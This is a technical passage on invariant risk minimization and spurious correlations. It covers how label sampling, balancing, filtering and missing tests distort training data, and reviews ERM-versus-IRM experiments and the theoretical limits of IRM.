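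*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) reverses EIIL's criterion. It assigns each trajectory of a physical or similar system to the environment that minimises the joint error. The number of environments need not be known. The assumption is that trajectories belong together if the same model fits them well. This makes sense when the law of motion differs between environments, as with pendulums of different lengths, but it does not identify which features are spurious.

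*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) adopts the usual premise of invariant learning, that a stable relationship exists, but only to motivate the search for diverse environments. Its formal guarantees do not rely on this premise, so they cannot show that a relationship the method learns is stable.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests its constructed environments before using them. It requires the features to carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment, and its weakest split has 0.396. It also checks whether the features account for the link between environment and label, and treats this as an assumption that IRM shares. But if the features fully account for that link, the split is uninformative for IRM, and exact IRM with a flexible model would return ERM's solution. A penalty on differences between environments may still change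 the model.

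## Filtering, subsampling and balancing a training set

Many training sets come as a single collection with no declared environments, but someone has usually selected the contents, for instance by subsampling a common class, balancing an attribute or dropping incomplete records. The selection identity covers all of these cases, but an invariance method cannot detect the change without a second environment for comparison.

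### Sampling on the label

When one label is rare, as in fraud detection, people often keep all the positive examples and only a small part of the negative ones. Let $k_1$ and $k_0$ be the probabilities of keeping an example with label 1 and label 0. As in the hospital example, selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of these rates, because the denominator of the selection identity cancels:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, S=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, S=1)} = \frac{k_1}{k_0}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)}.$$

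The log-odds of label 1 therefore shift by $\log(k_1/k_0)$, which is the same for every $x$. A logistic regression that fits the full data also fits the sample, with the same coefficients and a different intercept.

Suppose a training set keeps every positive and 1 in 99 negatives. For an example with a true probability of 0.10, the odds rise from 1/9 to 11, so the probability in the sample is about 0.92. A true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.50. A model trained on this sample still ranks examples correctly by risk, so it can pick out the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. Its probabilities are far too high, but anyone who knows the rates at which positives and negatives were kept can correct them by subtracting $\log 99$, about 4.6, from the log-odds.

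The dependence on $x$ is unchanged only on the log-odds scale. The difference in probability between the two examples above grows from 9 to 42 percentage points.

### When the label causes the features

If the features cause the label, $P(Y \mid x)$ is the stable relationship, and sampling on the label changes it. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, $P(x \mid Y)$ stays the same from place to place. By the formula behind the label balance criterion, the odds of label 1 given $x$ then change only with the ratio of the labels. Sampling on the label changes this ratio, which also varies without any selection. For example, if a symptom is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy, half of the people with the symptom have the disease where 10% of the population has it, and about 8% do where 1% of the population has it. Randomly removing healthy people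 from a dataset therefore has the same effect as collecting the data in a place where the disease is more common. A change in the frequency of the labels that leaves $P(x \mid Y)$ the same is called label shift.

Whether to equalise the classes in every environment therefore depends on the causal direction. Balancing makes $P(Y \mid x)$ agree across environments that differ only by label shift if the label causes the features, but it can make $P(Y \mid x)$ differ if the features cause the label. For example, suppose Y equals its only cause $X_1$ with probability 0.75, and $X_1$ is 1 in 50% of cases in one environment and 90% in another. Y is then 1 in 50% and 70% of cases, so balancing changes nothing in the first environment. In the second, it multiplies the odds of label 1 by 3/7, which lowers $P(Y=1 \mid X_1)$ from 0.75 to 0.56 at $X_1 = 1$ and from 0.25 to 0.125 at $X_1 = 0$. This probability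 now differs between the environments, so IRM would treat the true cause as unstable.

### Balancing the label against an attribute

Balancing the classes does not remove a correlation between the label and an attribute Z, such as the background of a picture, and it can make Z less balanced. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a quarter of the data has label 1. Z is 1 in all of these examples and in a third of the others, so it is 1 in half of the data. After balancing the classes, Z is 1 in two thirds of the data.

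People who want to break the correlation therefore balance the label and the attribute jointly. Schrouff and colleagues define the balanced distribution as

$$Q(x,y,z) = P(x,y,z)\,\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

Balancing gives less weight to combinations of label Y and attribute Z that occur more often than they would if Y and Z were independent, and more weight to those that occur less often. One can do this by dropping examples from the large groups, repeating examples from the small ones, or weighting the loss. Y and Z are then independent in the balanced data, but a model trained on it may still use Z.

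It doesn't use Z in the simplest case, where the label causes the stable features $v$, and Z is correlated with the label only through some outside variable. Then $P(v \mid y, z) = P(v \mid y)$, and in the balanced data

$$Q(y \mid v, z) = \frac{P(v \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(v \mid y')\,P(y')},$$

which does not contain $z$. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with MNIST digits, where the label says whether the digit is below 5. They covered the top of each image with red or blue noise, red for 95% of the images with one label and 10% of those with the other. A network trained on these images was right 93.7% of the time on similar images but only 71.7% of the time when colour and label were unrelated. After joint balancing, accuracy on the unrelated data was 88.0%. A simple classifier could no longer read the colour off the network's internal representation, whereas before balancing it succeeded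 99.6% of the time.

Three variations on this experiment had worse results. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on jointly balanced data, tested first on data like the training data and then on data where the label is unrelated to the attribute.

| Task | Like the training data | No association | Worst group, no association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
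| Digits with coloured noise and a cross | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with noise coloured by label and attribute together | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

A green cross appears at the top left or top right of each image, and its position also depends on the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced only colour against label, so the network could learn to predict the label from the cross's position instead. Balancing one known attribute does not protect against another that nobody thought of, even if the two are correlated. Here, balancing colour reduced the correlation between the cross's position and colour from −0.60 to −0.16.

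**Noise coloured by label and attribute together.** The noise has one colour if the label or the attribute is 1, and another if both are 0. Label and attribute are independent after balancing, like the two fair coins in the earlier example, but a model that uses the colour conditions on something both of them affect. If the colour were the only feature, the best predicted probability of label 1 would be 2/3 for the first colour and 0 for the second. The average prediction would then be 2/3 for examples with Z = 1 and 1/3 for those with Z = 0, although label 1 is equally common in both groups.

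**Reviews.** In this example, the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful, so the features cause the label. A hidden variable affects both the label and an artificial marker, letters added to common words such as "the". On data like the training data, the model scored 65.8% with class balancing alone and 57.4% with joint balancing. Schrouff and colleagues treat this drop as a drawback of joint balancing. But the class-balanced model presumably got part of its 65.8% by using the marker. When the marker was not associated with the label, that model scored only 55.8%, slightly less than the jointly balanced model.

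A small calculation shows what balancing does in this last case. Let X and U be independent fair coins, and let Z be a copy of U that may differ from U in new conditions. The probability of label 1 is 0.1 if neither X nor U is 1, 0.5 if exactly one is, and 0.9 if both are.

| X | Z | Share before | $P(Y=1)$ before | Share after | $P(Y=1)$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 20.2% | 0.794 |
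| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 29.8% | 0.700 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 29.8% | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 20.2% | 0.206 |

Balancing makes Y and Z independent, but it creates a new association between X and Z, which are now equal in only 40% of cases. Z also still helps to predict Y once X is known, though much less than before. Balancing changes the relationship between X and Y too, raising $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ from 0.7 to 0.738. The cause is Berkson's paradox, because X and U both affect Y and the balancing weights depend on Y.

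Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions on the original data that together are enough for joint balancing to work. First, the stable features must be independent of the attribute given the label. Second, all the other features must be independent of the label and the stable features given the attribute. The reviews violate the first condition, and the other two unsuccessful tasks violate the second. Joint balancing can also work when the conditions don't hold. Checking them on images or text requires knowing which features are stable.

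Combining balancing with another remedy can make results worse. A common alternative to balancing is to penalise a model during training if its predictions depend on the attribute. In the original review data, the text features that matter are independent of the marker, so the penalty doesn't remove useful information. On these data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy almost the same at every strength of the association. After balancing, the useful features and the marker are dependent, so the penalty also removes useful information. Combining balancing with the penalty lowered accuracy overall, and at medium penalty strengths accuracy varied more with the association.

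The cause of a failure is harder to identify in real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall 83.9%. Pre-training on other images raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, and using the penalty without balancing lowered it to 14.6%. They conclude that some further attribute is probably correlated with hair colour. They reach this conclusion by elimination, assuming that the label causes the features.

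### Patients who had a test

Missing data can filter a training set without anyone intending it. Doctors order many tests only when something worries them, and a model that uses a test result can learn only from patients who had the test. For example, one version of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation needs a urine test that doctors often order in response to a clinical sign.

Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, compares two models. The restricted model uses only routine predictors X, which are available for everybody, and the extended model adds the test result Z. With S = 1 for patients who had the test, the non-invariance of the restricted model is

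$$\delta_{X,S} = P(Y \mid X, S=1) - P(Y \mid X).$$

Selecting only tested patients creates no bias if doctors decide whom to test using only the routine predictors, because the fraction in the selection identity is then one. Bias arises when doctors also respond to signs of the disease that the restricted model leaves out. Adding Z removes this bias only if X and Z together account for everything that links those signs to the outcome.

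Delord simulated several scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets of 2,000 patients, about half of whom were tested. A hidden disease process affected the outcome, a routine predictor, the test result and another visible sign. When only the routine predictor influenced testing, the restricted model's average error for untested patients was at most 0.06 percentage points. When the other sign influenced testing, the model overestimated their risk by about 5.2 points. The extended model still had an error of 2.8 points when given the untested patients' true test results, which are available only in a simulation.

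A common remedy is to fill in the missing results using those of tested patients with the same routine predictors. This assumes that tested and untested patients with the same predictors have similar results, which is false when doctors ordered tests because something else worried them. Delord proves that the filled-in model has the same average error as the restricted one. In the simulation, the two errors were 5.28 and 5.25 points.

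He then looked at 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors had measured blood lactate within a day in about half of them. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others. A restricted model trained on the measured patients predicted a death rate of 12.3% for the unmeasured ones. The routine predictors therefore account for about six of the eight percentage points between the groups, leaving 1.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Filling in the lactate values left an error of 2.00 points.

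Doctors' reactions to other signs are a plausible explanation. Measured patients were much more often on a ventilator (78% against 44%), and ventilation predicted measurement even after accounting for the routine predictors. But the restricted model is a logistic regression fitted to sicker patients than those it was applied to, so some of the error could come from the shape of the curve rather than from selection.

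### Comparing groups

Selection also makes a finished model harder to evaluate. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model usually has different error rates in different groups, even if nobody has selected the data. A difference in errors between groups, such as men and women, is therefore not necessarily a fault, although a common fairness check counts it as one.

Suppose a feature divides people into those with a 5% risk of disease and those with a 40% risk, and these risks are the same in two groups. Among rules based on this feature, predicting "no disease" for everybody makes the fewest errors in each group. If 90% of the first group and half of the second have the low risk, the error rates are 8.5% and 22.5%. The second group's error rate is higher because a larger share of its members have a 40% risk, and their outcomes are harder to predict.

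Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose comparing each group with the whole population after weighting the population to match the group on some control variable. If we give the population the same mix of low and high risk as the first group, its error rate is also 8.5%. The right control variable depends on the causal structure. The features explain the difference in error rates when the risk given the features is the same in every group. The label explains it under label shift, if the model does not use group membership. If the model is optimal for each group, its risk score explains the difference.

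In a test on United States census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity, differences in the features explained much of the gap in performance when predicting income. They generally did not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance, and telling the model a person's group improved its predictions for nearly all groups. However, controlling for the features does not show that a model is good. If the risk given the features is the same in every group, a terrible model that ignores group membership passes the test, as does the optimal one.

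The effect of selecting data depends on which attributes the selection used. If it used only group membership, a model that is optimal for each group in the selected data is also optimal in the full population. Selecting only on the label gives wrong probabilities, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in each group. Selecting on both removes this guarantee. Suppose the data contain every positive, but only 1 in 99 negatives from one group and 1 in 9 from the other. People with a true risk of 10% then appear to have a risk of 92% in one group and 50% in the other. A test set selected in the same way would make both figures look correct. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that such an evaluation may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

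### Filters that score each example

Curators of large datasets often use a program to score every example and keep only those whose scores fall in a certain range. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured how this affects spurious correlations in ten benchmark datasets. They used the largest value of $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$ over all labels $y$ and attributes $a$. This value is 1 if there is no association. If land birds and water birds are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background, it is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

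A filter changes this number only if its score separates usual examples from unusual ones. Scores from training a model on the data often do. One such score counts how often the model learns an example and then forgets it. On Waterbirds, its average precision at finding birds on the unusual background was 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for guessing. Scores based on distances in a pre-trained representation performed close to guessing on the more realistic datasets.

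If a trained model relies on a spurious feature, keeping only the examples that are easy for it is like keeping one of the two groups that EIIL would create and discarding the other. In Colored MNIST, with a model that uses only colour, this filtering would preserve the stable relationship but make colour a perfect predictor, because it would remove the images that could have shown that colour is spurious.

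Keeping the difficult examples can weaken the spurious correlation, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that this does not reliably make the model more robust. On small random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Random selection preserves the correlation on average, but a random tenth of the training set contains only about six of the 56 water birds on land.

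In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of web text from Common Crawl and counted the sentences each removed by the gender and origin of the people mentioned. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, while the strictest quality filter removed 33.1% of the sentences about Western women and 44.6% of those about Western men. If we apply the quality filter's removal rates to the number of people mentioned, the share of women rises from 21.5% to 24.7%. The association between gender and origin hardly changes, with an odds ratio of 1.33 before filtering and 1.28 after, because the filter removes more men than women by a similar factor for both origins.

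Filtering images may change the correlation between age and gender in a dataset, even when neither is a criterion. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that keeps the 30% of 12.8 billion web images whose captions fit best according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The filter excluded data about older women and younger men at higher rates. If it excludes both groups more often than it excludes younger women and older men, women in the remaining data will be younger relative to men than they were before.

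## Experiments on how environments are built

Experimenters usually pick a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that is easy to learn, and build two training environments in which it predicts the label to different degrees, rather than looking for an attribute on which to split a finished dataset. The split is therefore informative by design, so these experiments mostly test whether IRM can use a good split.

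### Shortcuts from three sources

Grunenwald and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments, comparing ERM and IRM on three collections of text. These were 100,000 Amazon book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles on four topics (AG News), and 87,533 film plots from IMDB, each a thriller or a romance. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. Its weights stayed frozen and training adjusted only a linear layer on top, so ERM and IRM fit the same parameters and differed only in their objective.

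Each dataset got a shortcut in three different ways:

- The label produces the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews, before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. Before this, they flipped 20% of the training labels at random.
- A hidden variable affects both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
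- Selection produces the shortcut. Here they inserted nothing, but dropped examples until typical ones made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. A typical helpful review has four or five stars, and a typical unhelpful one has one or two. Typical romances have long plot descriptions and typical thrillers short ones, and each news topic has a typical range of lengths.

The test data reverse the shortcut completely. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM, averaged over three runs.

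| Source of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| A hidden variable | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but on validation data like the training data it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The film plots show that ERM can rely heavily on a shortcut. A rule based only on length would be right for about 80% of the training plots, and ERM scored 79.4% on the validation data.

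The evidence is weaker for confounding than for the other two sources. Grunenwald and colleagues also ran a sweep over four penalty weights and four levels of label noise, and ERM had higher test accuracy than IRM in every confounding case, at every penalty weight. On Amazon reviews with 20% noise, ERM scored 75.2% and IRM at most 72.3%. The sweep averages over two strengths of the shortcut, which might explain why it conflicts with the main result, but they describe IRM as consistently better and don't discuss the conflict. They also used test accuracy from this sweep to choose the penalty weight of 100, which requires data from the test distribution.

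The selection experiment covers only one of the two dangers that Arjovsky and colleagues warned about. It creates a spurious correlation but leaves the stable relationship more or less intact. Selecting on both label and star rating links the two, as selecting on two coins does, and IRM learns to ignore the link. The classes stay balanced in both environments. By Chen and colleagues' label balance criterion, the relationship between the rest of the text and the label therefore stays the same if the rest of the text is unrelated to the rating within each class. That condition is doubtful for reviews, since people who give one star also write differently.

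A small change to the selection would have made the true signal look unstable. Suppose half of the reviews in each class are typical, and we drop atypical ones until typical reviews make up 90% of the helpful class and 70% of the unhelpful class. We then keep 56% of helpful reviews and 71% of unhelpful ones. A review that had a 50% chance of being helpful in the full data now has a 44% chance. If the other environment kept balanced classes, this chance would differ between the two environments, and we would learn much more about bad splits from IRM's accuracy there.

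### How large the gap must be

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between environments. They kept the average strength at 85%, so a gap of 20 points means 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, the environments are like random halves, and IRM reduces to ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start dropping the shortcut, and IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

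They take this as encouraging for real data, where differences may be subtle, but these datasets are large. With 40,000 reviews in each environment, the difference between two rates near 85% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so a real gap of two points is eight standard errors. With 400 reviews in each, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the same gap is too small to distinguish from noise. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result that halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed.

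### Why these experiments add label noise

Label noise makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut, because it limits how well the rest of the text can predict the label. In the sweep on film plots where the label produced the shortcut, ERM's test accuracy fell from 51.6% without noise to 7.5% with 25% noise, while IRM's rose from 68.5% to 73.8%. On AG News without noise, however, ERM was more accurate than IRM (80.7% versus 73.3%), so IRM's advantage there depended on the noise.

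*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the stable features determine the label as well as anything in the input can, the shortcut adds no information beyond what those features provide. The best predictor from all the features is then the same in every environment, so the split is uninformative in the sense used earlier, no matter how much the shortcut's strength varies. Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people are like this, since an annotator looks at the animal and ignores the grass. They report that IRM lost its advantage on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label followed the digit without noise.

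Models can still go wrong in such cases, because many classifiers fit the training data equally well. In an example by Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals one binary feature, and a second feature usually agrees with it. Any linear classifier that gives the first feature more weight makes no errors in training, even if it also gives the second some weight. It fails in testing if the second feature takes more extreme values. Extra environments don't help, since the classifier makes no errors in them either. Ahuja and colleagues propose adding an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry as little information as possible. They prove that combining it with the invariance constraint works for linear classification if the features cover the same range in training and testing. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares how many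 examples ERM and IRM need, and likewise finds that the answer depends on how the data arise.

### Professions and actors' names

An inserted "moon" or "sun" is an artificial shortcut, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tried two more realistic ones. The first uses Bias in Bios, 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each of the ten tasks pairs a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. They resampled within each profession so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. All the test biographies are of people in their profession's gender minority. They again deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training biographies, because otherwise each profession's vocabulary makes it too easy to identify.

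Average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM did better on all ten pairs. Its gain over ERM was larger when the two professions had similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than when they had very different ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%). For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. With six professions at once, ERM scored 70.6% on the reversed data in a single run, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender. Gender seems to matter much less when the text separates the classes well.

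In the second task, ActorCorr, the model judges whether a film review is positive. An actor's name appears in 5% of the reviews, Morgan Freeman's in positive ones and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. This rule holds always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. To measure reliance on the names, Grunenwald and colleagues put the misleading name into test reviews and recorded how many points accuracy fell.

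| Method | Test accuracy | Cost, negative reviews | Cost, positive reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, penalty weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, penalty weight 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, penalty weight 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

A heavier penalty reduces the average accuracy lost when a name is added to a review, but it also makes the model less accurate. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that the last row looks better than it is because the two changes in accuracy have opposite signs and partly cancel. At this weight, adding Adam Sandler to a positive review makes the model more accurate, so it still reacts to the name, but in the wrong direction. If we ignore the signs, the average effect is about 10 points at a weight of 100 and 6 points at 75,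 so the heaviest penalty does not produce the most invariant model.

How common the shortcut is also matters. When a quarter of the reviews contained one of the names, ERM lost an average of 29.1 points. IRM with a penalty weight of 50 reduced this loss to 11.5 points and raised test accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. The best weight therefore depends on the shortcut, which one usually doesn't know in advance.

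### Three ways to vary a hidden cause

In the confounding experiments, the environments differ only in how closely the inserted word follows the hidden variable. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues compare this with two other ways of making environments from the same causal graph. They reason about these two but don't test them in experiments, so a small calculation is useful here.

Let X be a feature of the text, U the hidden variable, and Z the inserted word. X and U are independent, and each is either 0 or 1. X is 1 in half of cases. The chance of label 1 is 0.1, plus 0.4 if X is 1, plus another 0.4 if U is 1. In the first environment, U is 1 in half of cases, and Z matches U in 90% of cases. Each later row changes one thing.

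| Environment | $P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0)$ | $P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Z matches U in only 70% of cases | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| U adds 0.2 to the chance of label 1 instead of 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| U is 1 in only 10% of cases | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Changing how Z follows U affects only the shortcut. IRM can then reject Z and keep X, as in the experiments.

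Changing how strongly U affects the label breaks the validity condition, because the label's mean given its causes then differs between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues say that IRM then systematically fails. In this example, no prediction based on X and Z, not even a constant one, is optimal in both environments.

The validity condition still holds when U becomes more or less common, because the label depends on X and U exactly as before. But U is unobserved, so the best prediction from the observed variables can change. In the last row of the table U is rare, so when Z is 1 the chance that U is 1 is 50%, compared with 90% in the first row. The chance of label 1 given Z = 1 therefore falls from 66% to 50%. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that IRM succeeds only if the text contains enough stable information that doesn't depend on how common U is. The example doesn't contain enough,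 because the label's relationship with X changes too, and again no prediction is optimal in both environments.

This last case is probably the most common when people split a finished dataset. Splitting by date or place can easily produce one group where the hidden cause is common and another where it is rare, as the earlier split on a copy of H did. It can change how a shortcut follows the hidden cause only if the date or place already affects that link and nothing else relevant.

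### Earlier experiments on language

IRM had looked much less useful on text five years earlier. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested it on increasingly realistic problems. The task, as on MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another. They began with strings of letters and an artificial shortcut, then added an artificial shortcut to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Finally, they used two shortcuts that already exist in such data: patterns in the hypothesis that give away the answer, such as negation, and the number of words the two sentences share.

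The table gives results on test data where the shortcut misleads. The numbers are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives F1.

| Data | Shortcut | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of letters | extra letter | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI | extra marker in the hypothesis | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI | patterns in the hypothesis | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MNLI | shared words | 62.7% | 64.1% |

In the second row, a model trained without the marker scored 88.9%, so the shortcut lowered ERM's accuracy by about ten points, and IRM recovered less than half of that. Dranker and colleagues point out that the sentences predicted the label about 90% of the time and the marker predicted it about 80% of the time, so ERM training did not strongly favor relying on the marker. They added label noise in the experiment with letters but not here. They also trained the whole language model, while Grunenwald and colleagues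 froze theirs. Either difference could explain why the later gains are so much larger. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained models to future work.

Dranker and colleagues couldn't insert or remove the natural shortcuts, so they sorted existing examples. To sort by patterns in the hypothesis, they trained a model on the hypothesis alone. They called an example aligned if this model predicted its label correctly and misaligned if it predicted incorrectly, and set aside examples where the model had low confidence. Then they sampled one environment with 70% aligned examples and another with 90%, not counting those set aside. This resembles EIIL's split by errors, except that the researchers specified the spurious feature in advance.

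Sorting by errors uses the label, and it may have slightly damaged the stable relationship. Annotators agreed with each other much less often on the misaligned examples, so some of these are probably annotator errors rather than model errors. Suppose a careful reader would choose the recorded label for 95% of aligned examples and 80% of misaligned ones. The reader would then match the label 93.5% of the time in one environment and 90.5% in the other. IRM penalises this three-point difference as well as the shortcut's 20-point difference.

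IRM's results on natural shortcuts also varied a lot between runs. For shared words, the standard deviation was 3.9 points, more than twice IRM's average gain. When Dranker and colleagues reduced the data, some runs gave nearly random answers even on the training data. IRM did best when the shortcut was strong and common and there was plenty of data. On two separate test sets with somewhat different shortcuts, it did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

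According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues also used MNLI's genres, such as fiction or government reports, as natural environments, with limited benefit. In the main experiments, however, Dranker and colleagues constructed all the environments. Only the shortcut became more natural from one experiment to the next, so the results don't compare natural environments with constructed ones.

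### A shortcut that the environments missed

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) used comments from news sites to build environments that varied only one shortcut, the correlation between toxicity and mentions of a group, such as Muslims. In each environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. Comments that were toxic without mentioning the group, or mentioned it without being toxic, made up 20% of one training environment, 10% of the other and 90% of the test environment.

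| Group | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% |

Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that ignored the group could reach about 80%, so IRM closed at most a third of the gap. To find out what IRM had learned, they represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the length of the comment. IRM scored 62.3% with sums and 50.0%, no better than guessing, with averages. They conclude that IRM relied on comment length, which predicts toxicity about equally well in both environments but doesn't cause it.

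This conclusion is plausible but not certain. Summing also makes all the inputs larger, which can make them easier for a regularised model to fit. A score of exactly 50% could also come from a collapsed run like those Dranker and colleagues saw later. Still, if length is spurious, these environments could not reveal it, because they varied only how often a group was mentioned. Adragna and colleagues suggest using the sub-forums of a large site as natural environments, since these would differ in many ways at once. They didn't try this, and people in different forums might not apply the same standard of toxicity.

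IRM has mostly disappointed in experiments with ready-made environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on image datasets that came with separate domains, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat every other method, according to Dranker and colleagues. IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, as Grunenwald and colleagues report. These results have at least three possible explanations. The stable relationship may differ between domains, the shortcuts may not vary enough between domains, or IRM may fail even with good environments.

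### When the method fails with valid environments

The last explanation has strong theoretical support, some of it about the number of environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with stable features and $d_e$ spurious ones, where the link between the spurious features and the label differs in each environment. A vector $\mu_e$ describes this link in environment $e$. A weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights $p$, looks stable if $p \cdot \mu_e$ has the same value in all environments. With $E$ environments, this gives $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, which normally have a solution as long as $E$ is no larger than $d_e$. So with too few environments, one can nearly always combine spurious features into a predictor that looks stable.

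IRM selects this false predictor if it has a lower error than the stable one. In the simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the false predictor loses this advantage at about $d_e - \sigma_e^2 d_c$ environments, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the spurious features within a class. With 100 spurious features, 20 stable ones and a variance of 1, that is about 80 environments. The language experiments above used only two environments, which can work because each experiment had only one planted shortcut.

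Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a nonlinear predictor that behaves like the stable one on nearly all the training data and uses spurious features elsewhere. If the two predictors disagree on only a small fraction of training examples, a penalty barely distinguishes them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that an example's features identify its environment.

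Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in IRMv1, the version that people actually use. They simplify Colored MNIST to two features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, $X_1$ (the digit) disagrees with it with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and $X_2$ (the colour) disagrees with probability $\beta$, which varies. For a predictor that treats the two labels symmetrically, write $a$ for its output when both features are +1, and $b$ for its output when $X_1$ is +1 and $X_2$ is −1. With squared error, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

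$$a^2(1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta) + b^2(\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta) = a(1-\alpha-\beta) + b(\beta-\alpha).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them. Collecting the terms with $\beta$ gives

$$(b-a)\big[(1-2\alpha)(a+b) - 1\big] = 0.$$

One way to satisfy this is $a = b$, which means ignoring colour. The other is $a + b = 1/(1-2\alpha)$, which can hold for a predictor that uses colour. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the outputs $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$ satisfy the full equation.

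Kamath and colleagues used training environments in which colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time ($\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$). The predictor that uses colour has a lower training error than the stable one, so the linear form of IRM behind IRMv1 selects it. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time at test, the selected predictor has an error of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM. Adding more training environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 doesn't change which predictor is selected, although all of these environments are valid and informative.

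Solving the rest of the equation shows that the extra solutions exist only if the label noise $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. The usual Colored MNIST has 25% noise, so the best-known test of IRMv1 avoids this fault. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version with 10% noise and $\beta$ equal to 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and performed about the same.

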